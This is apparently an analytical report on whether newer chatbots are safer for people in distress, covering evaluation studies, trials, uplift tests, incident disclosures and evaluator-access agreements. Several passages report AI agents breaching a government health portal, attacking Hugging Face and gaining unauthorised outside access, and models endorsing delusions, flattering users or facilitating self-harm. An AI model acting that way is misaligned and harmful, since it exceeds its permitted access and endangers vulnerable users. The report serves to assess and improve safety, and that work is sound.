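GPT-4o's results hardly changed between the two dates, so differences in the prompts or grading are unlikely to explain GPT-5's improvement. The timing fits OpenAI's October 3 update, although outsiders can't see what OpenAI changed behind the API or exactly when. This is independent support for the claim that GPT-5 improved that autumn, at least in conversations about delusions, but it is not evidence about suicide or self-harm.

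The same finding weakens the study as evidence for the August release. If the researchers tested the updated GPT-5, their comparison with GPT-4o in ChatGPT may show the benefit of two months of further work. The sample is also small, and the two human graders' overall scores correlated only moderately (0.52). The main results were the same with either human grader or with GPT-5 as the grader.

### Replaying real conversations

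Researchers at Stanford University and elsewhere used conversations with people who had come to harm. Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *DelusionEval*, collected transcripts from 18 users who reported delusions and psychological harm linked to their use of chatbots. They selected 589 stretches of conversation, most of them about 20 messages long, and tested each model in these steps:

1. Give the model the real conversation up to one of the user's messages.
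2. Have the model write the next reply, and grade that reply for a particular behaviour, such as endorsing a delusion.
3. Discard the reply, restore the original chatbot's reply, and repeat the process at the user's next message.

GPT-5.1 did the grading, using instructions whose results had matched human labels 78% of the time in earlier work. GPT-5 itself was not among the models tested, so the comparison is between GPT-4o and its later successor GPT-5.4:

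| Share of replies showing the behaviour | Original transcripts | GPT-4o, tested again | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delusional themes and claims | 86.2% | 50.3% | 15.6% |
| Romantic or other relationship claims | 67.0% | 36.0% | 11.1% |
| Sycophancy | 62.2% | 35.5% | about 21% |
| Facilitating violence or self-harm | 11.7% | 6.7% | under 1% |

GPT-4o had written at least 64% of the original replies, yet it did much better when the researchers retested it. Some improvement was to be expected, because Moore and colleagues had deliberately picked parts of the transcripts where the chatbot behaved badly. OpenAI's own tests have the same selection problem. GPT-5.4 produced 82% fewer delusional replies than the original transcripts contained. The fairer comparison is with GPT-4o's retest, and there the reduction was 69%.

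Even the second figure probably favours GPT-5.4 somewhat, because most of the selected failures were GPT-4o's. The original chats may also have gone worse because of things the test leaves out, such as ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations. If so, the test underestimates how badly a model would behave in use.

Comparing GPT-5.4 with GPT-4o also makes the progress look larger. The older GPT-4 Turbo gave delusional replies 32.3% of the time, and GPT-5.4's rate is 52% lower than that. On sycophancy, GPT-5.4 has only returned to roughly GPT-4 Turbo's level. Part of the improvement since GPT-4o therefore reverses a decline that came with that model.

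GPT-5.4 discouraged violence or self-harm in 63.2% of the replies graded for this, compared with 25.0% in the original transcripts and 13.2% for GPT-4 Turbo. That is a large gain, but more than a third of GPT-5.4's graded replies still contained no discouragement.

The results also got worse in longer conversations. When the researchers added 350 messages before the usual stretch of conversation, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. A test that stops at 20 messages can miss this effect, and people in a delusional spiral may exchange thousands of messages with a chatbot.

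The test necessarily has GPT-5.4 continue a conversation in which another model has already endorsed the user's delusions. If the user had talked to GPT-5.4 from the start, the conversation might never have reached that point. But users can also bring existing delusions to a new model. With only 18 users, the test can't show how often either situation occurs.

### Simulated users and veiled requests

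In August 2026, the nonprofit Transluce published the largest of these tests, with more than 50,000 simulated conversations between chatbots and users experiencing suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. Transluce scored dozens of models on 14 behaviours. OpenAI and Anthropic sent it anonymised patterns from real chats, which it used to make the simulated users more realistic.

According to Axios' *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk*, leading models were far less likely than earlier versions to explicitly encourage suicide or reinforce delusions. But most were still too willing to help with requests such as writing suicide-related fiction or farewell notes, even when the user's distress should have been apparent. Axios doesn't report rates for individual models, so its account is better evidence about recent models in general than about GPT-5.

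Two smaller studies also found that newer models did better. In one, researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London tested five models on a simulated conversation with a user who believed that reality was a computer simulation. They tested each model at the first message, after 50 turns and after all 116. 404 Media reports that GPT-4o was among the riskiest models and GPT-5.2 among the safest. Because all the results come from one storyline, they are better evidence of how the models handle a long conversation than of how they handle different kinds of delusions.

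*Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) covered more kinds of user. The researchers simulated 30 user profiles, each combining a vulnerability such as depression or mania with something the user wanted, such as reassurance or permission to do something risky. Nine chatbots, including GPT-4o and GPT-5, each talked to every simulated user three times, for a total of 810 conversations. Newer models showed significantly less concerning behaviour than older ones, except for xAI's Grok models.

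Weilnhammer and colleagues also found that reducing one kind of risk could increase another. Reassuring someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder, for example, may calm them in the moment but keep the compulsion going. A model that becomes warmer towards people in despair could therefore do worse with people who repeatedly ask for reassurance.

### Why the tests disagree

The five main studies differ in more than their results:

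| Study | What the researchers tested | What the model received | Newer model compared with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCDH | August version of GPT-5, API | Individual prompts | More harmful answers: 53% against 43% |
| Shen and colleagues | August version of GPT-5, ChatGPT | Individual statements | No clear difference |
| Kirgis and colleagues | GPT-5, ChatGPT and API | 20 turns with a simulated user | A third as much bad behaviour in ChatGPT |
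| Moore and colleagues | GPT-5.4, API | Parts of real conversations | 69% fewer delusional replies |
| Transluce | Dozens of models | Many turns with simulated users | Newer models in general much less likely to encourage suicide or reinforce delusions |

Timing partly explains the different results. The two tests that found no improvement used GPT-5 as it was before the October update, while the three favourable ones used, or may have used, later models. But in Slingshot's tests, GPT-5.1 gave harmful answers far more often than GPT-5, which is evidence against steady improvement with each release.

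The kind of behaviour tested explains more of the difference between the results. The tests with the largest improvements measure whether a model agrees with a user's delusions, flatters the user or encourages suicide. CCDH mostly measured whether the model supplied harmful material when someone asked for it. A model can stop affirming delusions and still fail to notice why someone wants help with a piece of writing. Transluce examined both kinds of behaviour and found great progress on the first and much less on the second, so its results are easier to reconcile with CCDH's than the headlines suggest.

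GPT-5's training may have widened this difference. Earlier models mostly either complied with a risky request or refused it. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give what it calls safe completions, answers that are as helpful as safety allows. This replaces some refusals with partial answers, some of which a grader may consider harmful.

OpenAI found that when models trained to give safe completions make mistakes, those mistakes are less severe. CCDH's count of harmful answers would not show this gain because it does not measure severity. But OpenAI's evidence compares the reasoning version of GPT-5 with o3, an earlier reasoning model, and not with GPT-4o. Finding out whether GPT-5's harmful answers are less severe than GPT-4o's would require grading both models' answers to CCDH's prompts for severity. CCDH also argues that safe completions prevent unsafe answers less effectively than refusals did, according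 to MLex's *OpenAI’s latest model provides more harmful responses, NGO’s research says* (2025).

Graders also have to decide how to score an answer that contains both help and harm. Transluce found that such answers have become more common, for instance when a model urges a user to seek support but still supplies the harmful material. CCDH dismissed warnings next to dangerous content as a "token gesture". Slingshot's audit, which checked only for crisis resources, would have passed such an answer if it included a hotline number. Two careful studies could therefore grade the same answers and disagree about whether the newer model is safer.

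Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) describes tests by the company Mpathic in which leading chatbots mostly avoided dangerous answers about suicide but struggled when signs of risk were subtle or appeared gradually. A developer can therefore get a high score with prompts that state the risk plainly but learn little about how the model responds to users who hint at it.

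### Which versions of the claim survive

The best-supported version of the claim is that OpenAI's models from GPT-5.2 onwards are much less likely than GPT-4o to reinforce delusions in a long conversation. Researchers found this with both real transcripts and simulated users, and the differences are too large for imperfect graders to explain easily. It is also reasonable to believe that newer models encourage suicide less often, though there is less public evidence about OpenAI's models in particular.

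The October update probably improved how GPT-5 handled delusions. No outside study confirms the 65 to 80% figure, and none could without access to the same traffic. I would not infer from these tests that the August release was either safer or more dangerous than GPT-4o for people in distress.

None of these results supports the stronger claim that ChatGPT now handles mental distress well. Psychologists in the UK found in late 2025 that GPT-5 reinforced delusional thinking and missed signs of crisis, according to the OECD's *ChatGPT-5 Provides Unsafe Mental Health Advice, UK Study Finds* (2025). A model can make these mistakes and still be better than its predecessor. Moore and colleagues warn that even a strong result on their test is not evidence that a model is clinically safe. All of these tests predate GPT-6 Astra.

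These studies all grade models' answers, and none measures how the answers affect people. DelusionEval comes closest because it uses transcripts from users who reported harm, but those users never saw the newer models' replies. Doctors have begun to look for such harm in patients' health records, but the design of *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* cannot establish whether a chatbot caused it.

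## What is known about long-run outcomes

Researchers can only find out whether better answers leave people better off by following the people as well as grading the answers. Nobody appears to have done this to compare an older model with a newer one. Several studies have followed chatbot users for weeks or months, but each covers one product or AI use in general.

Even the graded-answer studies provide less evidence about behaviour more closely linked to injury. Moore and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 facilitated violence or self-harm less often than GPT-4o, but the comparison uses data from only eight users, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from 0 to 15 percentage points.

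### The trial by MIT and OpenAI

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week experiment by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers enrolled 2,539 American adults, of whom 981 finished, and asked them to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined three ways of talking (text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice) with three kinds of conversation (personal, non-personal or free choice).

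Participants filled in weekly questionnaires on four outcomes:

| Outcome and scale | Average at first measurement | Change per week | Difference for heavier use (one standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness (1–4) | 2.22 | −0.02 | +0.03 |
| Contact with other people (0–5) | 3.23 | −0.02 | −0.03 |
| Emotional dependence on the chatbot (1–5) | 1.45 | −0.01 (not significant) | +0.03 |
| Problematic, compulsive use (1–5) | 1.20 | 0.00 | +0.02 |

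People became slightly less lonely and slightly less sociable, by about 0.08 points each over the four weeks. Every group used a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could explain both changes, as Fang and colleagues acknowledge. (*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), a trial of the companion app Replika, did include a group without AI, but it lasted only three weeks.)

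In this weekly analysis, neither the voice nor the kind of conversation made a statistically significant difference to any outcome. The abstract nevertheless reports, from a separate regression, that voice chatbots at first seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text chatbots. The test statistics in the March 2025 version imply that this regression used 4,905 data points, five for each of the 981 people. Counting one person's five entries as independent can make chance differences look significant.

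Fortune (2025) reported that ChatGPT might be making its most loyal users lonelier. Participants in the underlying research chose how long to talk, so the result doesn't show that heavy use caused loneliness. Someone whose month is going badly may talk to a chatbot more.

The trial can't show whether a newer model is better for people than an older one, because all participants used GPT-4o. Its results may not apply to later versions of GPT-4o either, because OpenAI released an update that made the model more sycophantic a month after the paper came out.

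### Other trials and longer follow-up

A study by the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), came closer to comparing models. The researchers altered the internal activity of one open model, Llama-3.1-70B, to make five versions whose conversational style ranged from cold and formal to very warm and relationship-seeking. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk with one version every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people talked to the model once and returned a month later.

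In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points. Users of the relationship-seeking versions became more attached and reported more sadness when conversations ended. Four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to their psychological or social health.

A developer that chose between these versions after one conversation would therefore have overestimated how much people would keep liking the warm ones. This matters for successive releases because Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models from 2023 to 2025 and found that newer ones were more relationship-seeking, by about one point a year on a 10-point scale. But a new release differs from the old one in many traits, not just the one that varies across their five versions.

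The longest randomised trial lasted six months and tested a specialised product. Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez (2026), in *The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care*, gave half of 1,964 Mexican women with psychological distress free access to Mindsurf, an app with an AI agent based on cognitive behavioural therapy. The other half had to wait for access. Access improved mental health by about 0.3 standard deviations, comparable to the effect of psychotherapy, and made severe symptoms up to 27% less common.

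The trial also showed that use can be a poor measure of benefit. In the first week, 82% of the women with access used the app, but fewer than 10% were still using it at six months. A developer judging the app by retention would have concluded that it was failing, yet the improvement persisted. Some women had access for three months and others for six, again at random. The longer access raised use by 39% but brought no additional benefit.

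Results also depend on which outcome researchers measure. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a trial of another well-being app among students, reports an increase in positive feelings but no reduction in negative ones such as anxiety and depression.

Observational studies can cover more people or a longer period, but they must account for differences between people who use AI and people who don't. In *Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes*, Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026) used several waves of a US survey to imitate a randomised trial, weighting frequent and infrequent AI users to make them comparable. Among the 3,109 people who returned for follow-up, frequent users scored 0.18 points lower on a 27-point depression scale, with a 95% interval from 0.94 lower to 0.59 higher.

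This is reasonable evidence against a large average effect, though only 16% of the original participants returned. It is weak evidence against rare harm, because if AI use made 1 person in 1,000 worse by 10 points, the average would rise by 0.01, far too little for the survey to detect. Perlis and colleagues say they cannot exclude harm to vulnerable people.

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a companion service, and reached 439 of them again about 12 months later. Those who were still deeply engaged with chatbots spent less time with other people and reported lower well-being. The links were weak, and the researchers measured engagement, time with others and well-being in the same follow-up survey, so people who felt worse may have withdrawn from others and turned to chatbots, rather than the reverse.

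*Investigating the relationships of ChatGPT usage for various purposes with well-being* followed 3,533 Japanese adults for six months to compare different uses of ChatGPT. A search of the literature found no trial that randomly assigned people to an older or a newer release of the same chatbot. Comparisons of model generations, such as *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), have used scripted users.

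### Novices in the laboratory

For misuse, the outcome of interest is whether a model helps someone do harm they could not have done otherwise. Researchers call the increase in what people can do with AI "uplift" (*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, 2026). Developers often use knowledge tests as a proxy for uplift, and leading models outperform experts on several biology tests.

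*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this knowledge helps people in a real laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Everyone could use the internet, and a random half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers turned off. The main outcome was whether participants completed a set of core tasks, chosen to represent work that someone could misuse.

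Four of the 77 people with models completed the set of tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). But those with models were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

The result was very different for tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The novices with models also beat experts on three of the four task sets that had an expert baseline. The models often did even better alone, so the novices were not getting the most out of them.

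The proxy therefore overstated how much the models of mid-2025 helped novices with physical work. The 2026 review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* likewise suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work. Developers should be careful about treating a rise or fall in a biology score as a change in danger.

However, the laboratory result does not prove safety. By the formula given earlier for comparing two models, a trial of this size has an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the completion rate only if the rate goes from 6.6% to about 22% or more. The trial also tested models that developers soon replaced. OpenAI had already released GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 when Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, and today's models are far more capable.

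*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes dealing with this delay by forecasting. Researchers would use past trials to learn how benchmark scores relate to uplift, predict each new model's uplift from its scores, and run new trials only as spot checks or when the forecast is worrying. This is the trial-level approach from medicine, and it needs many trials of different models. The forecast would also depend heavily on whether those trials took place in a laboratory or on a screen.

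Developers can also run trials before release. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a study that used 527 red teams of non-experts to compare access to an unreleased model with access to the internet. A study like this would directly test a claim that the new model is safer than the last if it added a group using the previous model.

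### Designs that could compare two models

Developers replace models within months, while many harms take longer to appear. It would help to run a randomised holdout, in which the developer keeps a random group of consenting users on the old model for, say, a year after everyone else has moved to the new one. Running and maintaining two models takes computing power away from other uses. The holdout also raises an ethical problem, because a developer that believes the new model is safer would be withholding it from people at risk. An independent board with the power to stop the trial, like the one in CAST, would limit that danger.

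A second difficulty is that users choose their model. People who switch early may be heavier users or more willing to pay, so their health could differ for reasons unrelated to the model. The developer can avoid this with a staggered release that gives accounts the new model in random order. Little is lost, since everyone gets the model in the end, and this raises fewer ethical objections than a long holdout. But a release spread over six weeks allows only a six-week comparison, which is too short to detect slow harms. Users should also know that the developer is studying what happens to them.

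The product may change during a study. Zhang and colleagues could not tell whether Character.AI had altered its models between their two surveys. Freezing both models would solve this, but it would leave known faults unrepaired, which is hard to defend if a fault concerns suicide. It is better to allow urgent repairs, record the date of every change, and introduce less urgent updates at random times for different users. The study then compares two releases as the developer maintained them. This approach requires careful records and slows ordinary improvements.

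Serious harms are also rare, and researchers would have to count all of them because usually nobody can tell which ones a chatbot contributed to. Suppose 100 in every million users need hospital treatment for self-harm each month with the old model, and 95 with the new one. A trial would need about 61 million user-months per model, or 5 million people on each for a year, to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference. *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users, so the two groups would make up about 1% of them. A large developer has enough users for such a trial but doesn't know which of them end up in hospital.

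In a case-control study, researchers find people who have suffered the harm, choose similar users who have not, and ask which model each person used. With four comparison users for each injured person, and half of all users on each model, detecting the same 5% difference would take about 15,000 injured people and 60,000 others. If the new model reduced injuries by a third, about 240 injured people would be enough. The method works only while both models are in use, and it is most reliable when users were given one model or the other by chance. Researchers would also have to ask people who have recently been through a crisis, or bereaved families, for private records.

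Researchers can also get more events from fewer people by studying those at highest risk. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* proposes following adolescents with suicidal thoughts, for example after a hospital stay, and measuring their chatbot use and symptoms frequently. To be ethical, such a study needs staff who can step in when a participant is in danger, and their help may prevent some of the harm the researchers want to measure.

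All these designs need data that developers and health services hold separately. A trusted third party could match consenting users' model versions and dates of use to their hospital and death records. A simple comparison of models would not require the text of any conversation. The approval process would be slow and would differ between countries, and people who agree to take part may differ from those who refuse. A leak could reveal both someone's illness and their use of a chatbot.

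Linked records would still miss harm that never reaches a doctor. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes users who lose sleep, use a chatbot compulsively or withdraw from other people over days or weeks, even when no single answer is overtly unsafe. Finding these harms would take repeated surveys as well.

### What incident reports can show

Reports of real incidents describe what has already happened, so they don't rely on proxies. By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In one, an agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, and the government did not learn of it until September (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). In July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had gained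 unauthorised access to outside organisations during testing, according to CBS News.

One well-documented incident is enough to disprove a claim that a model never does something. It can also lead to a better test, as the Hugging Face incident did for GPT-6 Astra. But incident counts can't show whether newer models are safer without the number of tasks each model performed. If a new model causes half as many incidents as the old one but has performed a tenth as many tasks, its incident rate is five times as high.

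Delays in disclosure make the newest model look safer. If incidents take three months to come to light, which is how long the government took to learn of the Medicare breach, a model released in September will have an almost clean record in October. Most of OpenAI's 19 cases date from before it released Astra, so a short list of incidents for Astra would have been weak evidence of its safety at that point.

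The number of incidents a company reports can change because the company changes what it looks for or publishes. OpenAI's disclosures range from the breach of a government health portal to agents that accessed public information on the websites of the US Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission. If a company starts to publish minor cases, its total will rise even if its models behave better. Improved monitoring also raises the total, so a company that looks less carefully will appear safer.

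The incident counts are also small. Suppose an old model had 12 incidents and a new one had 6, with equal use and equally thorough reporting. Two equally safe models would produce a split at least this uneven about 24% of the time.

Reports of psychological harm have similar gaps. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, a review of news coverage, found at least three suicides or suicide attempts in which relatives or clinicians believed a chatbot had played a part. According to the review, these accounts reflect the interpretations of families and journalists. Lawsuits reveal more cases, but only those someone decides to pursue.

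The Human Line Project, a Canadian organisation, has collected almost 450 accounts of delusional spirals linked to chatbots. Most involve ChatGPT, but it is also the most widely used chatbot, so this doesn't show that it is more dangerous than its rivals. People submit their own cases, so the collection can't show how common such spirals are. It does suggest looking beyond conversations that start with someone seeking therapy, since the founder estimates, according to Mills Rodrigo, that only about 5% of these did.

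Outsiders could use incident reports to compare models only if the developer published every case that meets a fixed definition, with its severity, the exact model version, and the dates it happened and was discovered. The developer would also have to publish how many tasks each version performed and how much of that work the developer monitored. Outsiders could then compare two models after the same length of time in use, although there might still be too few severe incidents to tell the models apart.

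## Who pays for the evidence and who controls it

Outsiders can't work out a model's incident rate unless the developer gives them its records. Most other evidence about whether a new model is safer also depends on a company. A company can influence a study by paying for it, holding the data, choosing the tests and the comparator, or deciding whether anyone may publish the results. Different organisations often play these roles within the same study.

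Google paid for the audit of HELM Safety but had little chance to use it to make its own models look good, because the results came from a public leaderboard and the comparison of developers left out Google's models.

In a pilot programme for outside researchers, Anthropic held the data, while its partners chose the research questions and designed the studies. Anthropic limited its right to review their work to a few matters, such as users' privacy and information that could help people break its rules. The partners never saw any conversations. Anthropic says that, after a legal and privacy review, they received only aggregated results, such as descriptions of groups of conversations and the number in each. They therefore had to trust the results that Anthropic's software produced.

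A company can decide what becomes public even when an outside group does the testing. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, carries out limited reviews for Anthropic and needs the company's approval to publish its findings.

A study free of company influence can also come from someone with an interest in the result. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) chose its own prompts, judged the answers and published the results. But it is a campaign group, and a finding that GPT-5 is more dangerous than GPT-4o helps its cause.

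### Who was behind the main studies

| Study | Who ran it | Who paid | Who supplied the data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's October 2025 update | OpenAI | Not stated | OpenAI | Favourable: 65–80% fewer undesired answers |
| Deployment simulation (Williams and colleagues) | OpenAI | Not stated | OpenAI, plus public conversations | Mixed: better than OpenAI's usual tests, no better than assuming no change |
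| Four-week ChatGPT trial (Fang and colleagues) | MIT (seven authors) and OpenAI (four) | Not stated | Participants and OpenAI | Mostly unfavourable: heavier users were lonelier |
| Tests and audit of Ash (Stamatis and colleagues) | Slingshot AI (four of six authors) | Not stated | Slingshot AI | Favourable to Ash |
| Simulated users in distress (Axios) | Transluce | Not stated | Transluce, with anonymised usage patterns from OpenAI and Anthropic | Mixed: newer models better, but with serious gaps |
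| Prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs | CCDH | Unclear | CCDH | Unfavourable to GPT-5 |
| Psychotic prompts (*JAMA Psychiatry*) | Shen and colleagues | Unclear | Shen and colleagues | Unfavourable: no version reliably gave appropriate answers |
| Audit of HELM Safety | Stewart and colleagues | Google | Stanford's public leaderboard | Critical of single safety scores |

Where a company's own staff did the work, the company presumably paid at least their salaries. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, each of the 981 people who finished also received $100, or about $98,000 in all, but the acknowledgements don't name a funder. OpenAI helped to run the study, and its researchers removed any personal details from the conversations before passing them to MIT. The paper still linked heavy use of OpenAI's product to loneliness.

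Slingshot had more control over its study of Ash. It supplied the chatbot and the real conversations, and its staff wrote most of the paper. However, the test prompts came from other researchers, and a university ethics board approved the work. Stamatis and colleagues describe the audit's three missed cases of self-injury risk as "edge cases" more than true misses, and they quote one of the three users praising Ash.

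All three cases came from the September conversations, when a single flag from the automated reader triggered a review. For December, the researchers required three flags out of four, and the psychologists found no misses. The chatbot may have improved, or the higher threshold may have filtered out similar cases. The paper reports the counts and the thresholds, so readers can see that both explanations are possible.

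Transluce chose what to measure, but it depended on OpenAI and Anthropic for the usage patterns. If those patterns had left out an unusual kind of distress, Transluce might not have noticed. Transluce became one of OpenAI's official assessors in November 2026, three months after publishing the study.

### The assessor agreements of late 2026

In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's systems. Anthropic made a similar commitment, but the two companies then agreed to quite different terms.

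On October 15, Anthropic announced an arrangement with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR staff received company computers, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic's employees may talk to them as they would to a colleague working on the same risks. The exceptions are customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture.

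OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16. Apollo's terms are the most detailed of those made public, and thezvi quotes them at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo will have a team of six inside OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI can request publication delays, according to its announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026).

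| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction | Anthropic can require it, in narrow categories set in advance | OpenAI can request it for confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| Comment on redactions | METR can describe them and say whether they were justified, without revealing the content | Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions |
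| Delay | No such right reported | OpenAI can request one |
| Veto | None | No general veto reported, but there is a restriction on what employees tell Apollo |

The restriction on employees' statements could matter more than the rule on redactions. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer says that a team dropped a test after a bad result, and no document records the decision. If OpenAI declines to confirm this, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined and how this limits Apollo's conclusions, but it can't report what the engineer said.

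OpenAI also decides which employees Apollo can speak to. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee therefore can't easily raise a complaint in confidence. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, also objects that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that the industry has no standards yet for such assessments, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

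The other three agreements differ in scope. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will carry out two assessments, one of alignment and one of monitoring, focused on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI acknowledges that this is narrower than the assessment METR proposed in October. Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment tests OpenAI runs after training. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that Transluce can use only the models, documents and researchers OpenAI has approved. Mother Jones' parent company has sued OpenAI.

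Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will monitor training runs and help fix undesired behaviour. It will publish its findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. This work is useful, but it is closer to helping build a safer model than to auditing one.

Even a short delay could matter because models change quickly. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days after GPT-6 Astra, so a report on GPT-6 Astra that was delayed by three months would have come out after GPT-6.2 Astra.

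The agreements also don't directly address the claim that a new model is safer than the last. Apollo will assess four propositions: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions, that demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that monitors would detect the reasoning behind it. All four could be true of a model that is less safe than its predecessor. To compare the two, Apollo would have to examine both in the same way.

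### Whether funding changes results

Medicine has the best measurements of what sponsorship does. Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017), in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review for the medical evidence organisation Cochrane, brought together 75 papers that compared drug and device studies by source of funding. The risk ratios below show how often something occurred in studies sponsored by the manufacturer, relative to other studies:

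| | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Favourable results on effectiveness | 1.27 (1.19–1.37) |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 (0.64–2.93) |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 (1.19–1.51) |
| Agreement between results and conclusions | 0.83 (0.70–0.98) |
| Low risk of bias from blinding | 1.25 (1.05–1.50) |

If 50 of every 100 independent studies found that a treatment worked, about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies would. The result on harms is the closest to a safety claim, but it is inconclusive because the interval includes both a large sponsor effect and no effect.

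The sponsored studies did better than the others on blinding (keeping patients or researchers from knowing who received which treatment) and no worse on the other standard checks for bias. But a sponsor can run a rigorous trial and still favour its product by comparing it with a weak alternative or measuring a convenient outcome. This is a particular risk with AI safety claims because the developer usually picks the older model and the prompts for the comparison.

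The review does not prove that money caused the whole difference. Companies may spend more on products that are already likely to work, so sponsored studies would have better results even if everyone were impartial. That explanation works less well when a study's conclusions are more favourable than its own data, because the quality of the product can't account for that gap.

Company research on AI shows signs of this gap. In the abstract of the deployment simulation paper, Williams and colleagues say that the method beat OpenAI's usual tests. They don't mention there that it failed to beat the no-change forecast, though they report this openly in the text. They also thank Gaby Raila, an OpenAI spokesperson, for feedback, although this doesn't show that she influenced the findings. Academics without a sponsor write flattering abstracts too, so one example can't show that working for OpenAI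 caused the omission.

Nobody appears to have measured a sponsor effect in AI safety research as the Cochrane review did in medicine. The eight studies in the table above can't provide that measurement, because they address different questions about different models. A proper comparison would need many pairs of studies, one by a developer and one by outsiders, with each pair addressing the same question about the same model.

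Two organisations with different interests ran roughly comparable tests of GPT-5. CCDH, a campaign group, judged 53% of the model's answers harmful. Slingshot, which sells a chatbot for emotional support, put 30 of CCDH's prompts to GPT-5 and judged 20 to 31% of the answers harmful. Slingshot would benefit if GPT-5 looked dangerous, yet its figure was much lower than CCDH's.

The two figures were produced differently, so comparing them is not a clean test of whether financial interests influenced the results. CCDH counted answers to 120 prompts, while Slingshot used repeated answers to 30, slightly edited the definition of harm, and had an OpenAI model, GPT-4o, grade the answers. Still, the figures show that knowing who would profit from a result isn't enough to predict its direction.

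### The developers' reply

Developers can answer that only they have the data and the expertise, and that a sponsored result can be correct. Their case on data is strong, because no outsider could have checked forecasts against ChatGPT traffic as Williams and colleagues did. That study also produced some of the best evidence against OpenAI's own release tests, which a reader who ignored all company research would have missed.

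Expertise is a weaker argument, because outsiders often lack time more than skill. When two METR researchers and one from another nonprofit investigated the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI gave them two days on site, later extended to six. Mother Jones reports that they had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, although they considered the agents' judgement significantly worse than human researchers'. OpenAI could have helped by giving them more time.

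Outsiders can do some of the research even when a developer controls the data. Anthropic's pilot and the patterns that Transluce received both let outsiders use private conversations without reading them. The results still depend on how the company selects and groups the conversations, but the company no longer chooses the research question.

I would treat a developer's study as real evidence that needs checking. How much checking it needs depends less on who paid for it than on whether anyone outside the developer could have chosen a different test, examined the data or published unwelcome results.

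### Safeguards for each kind of influence

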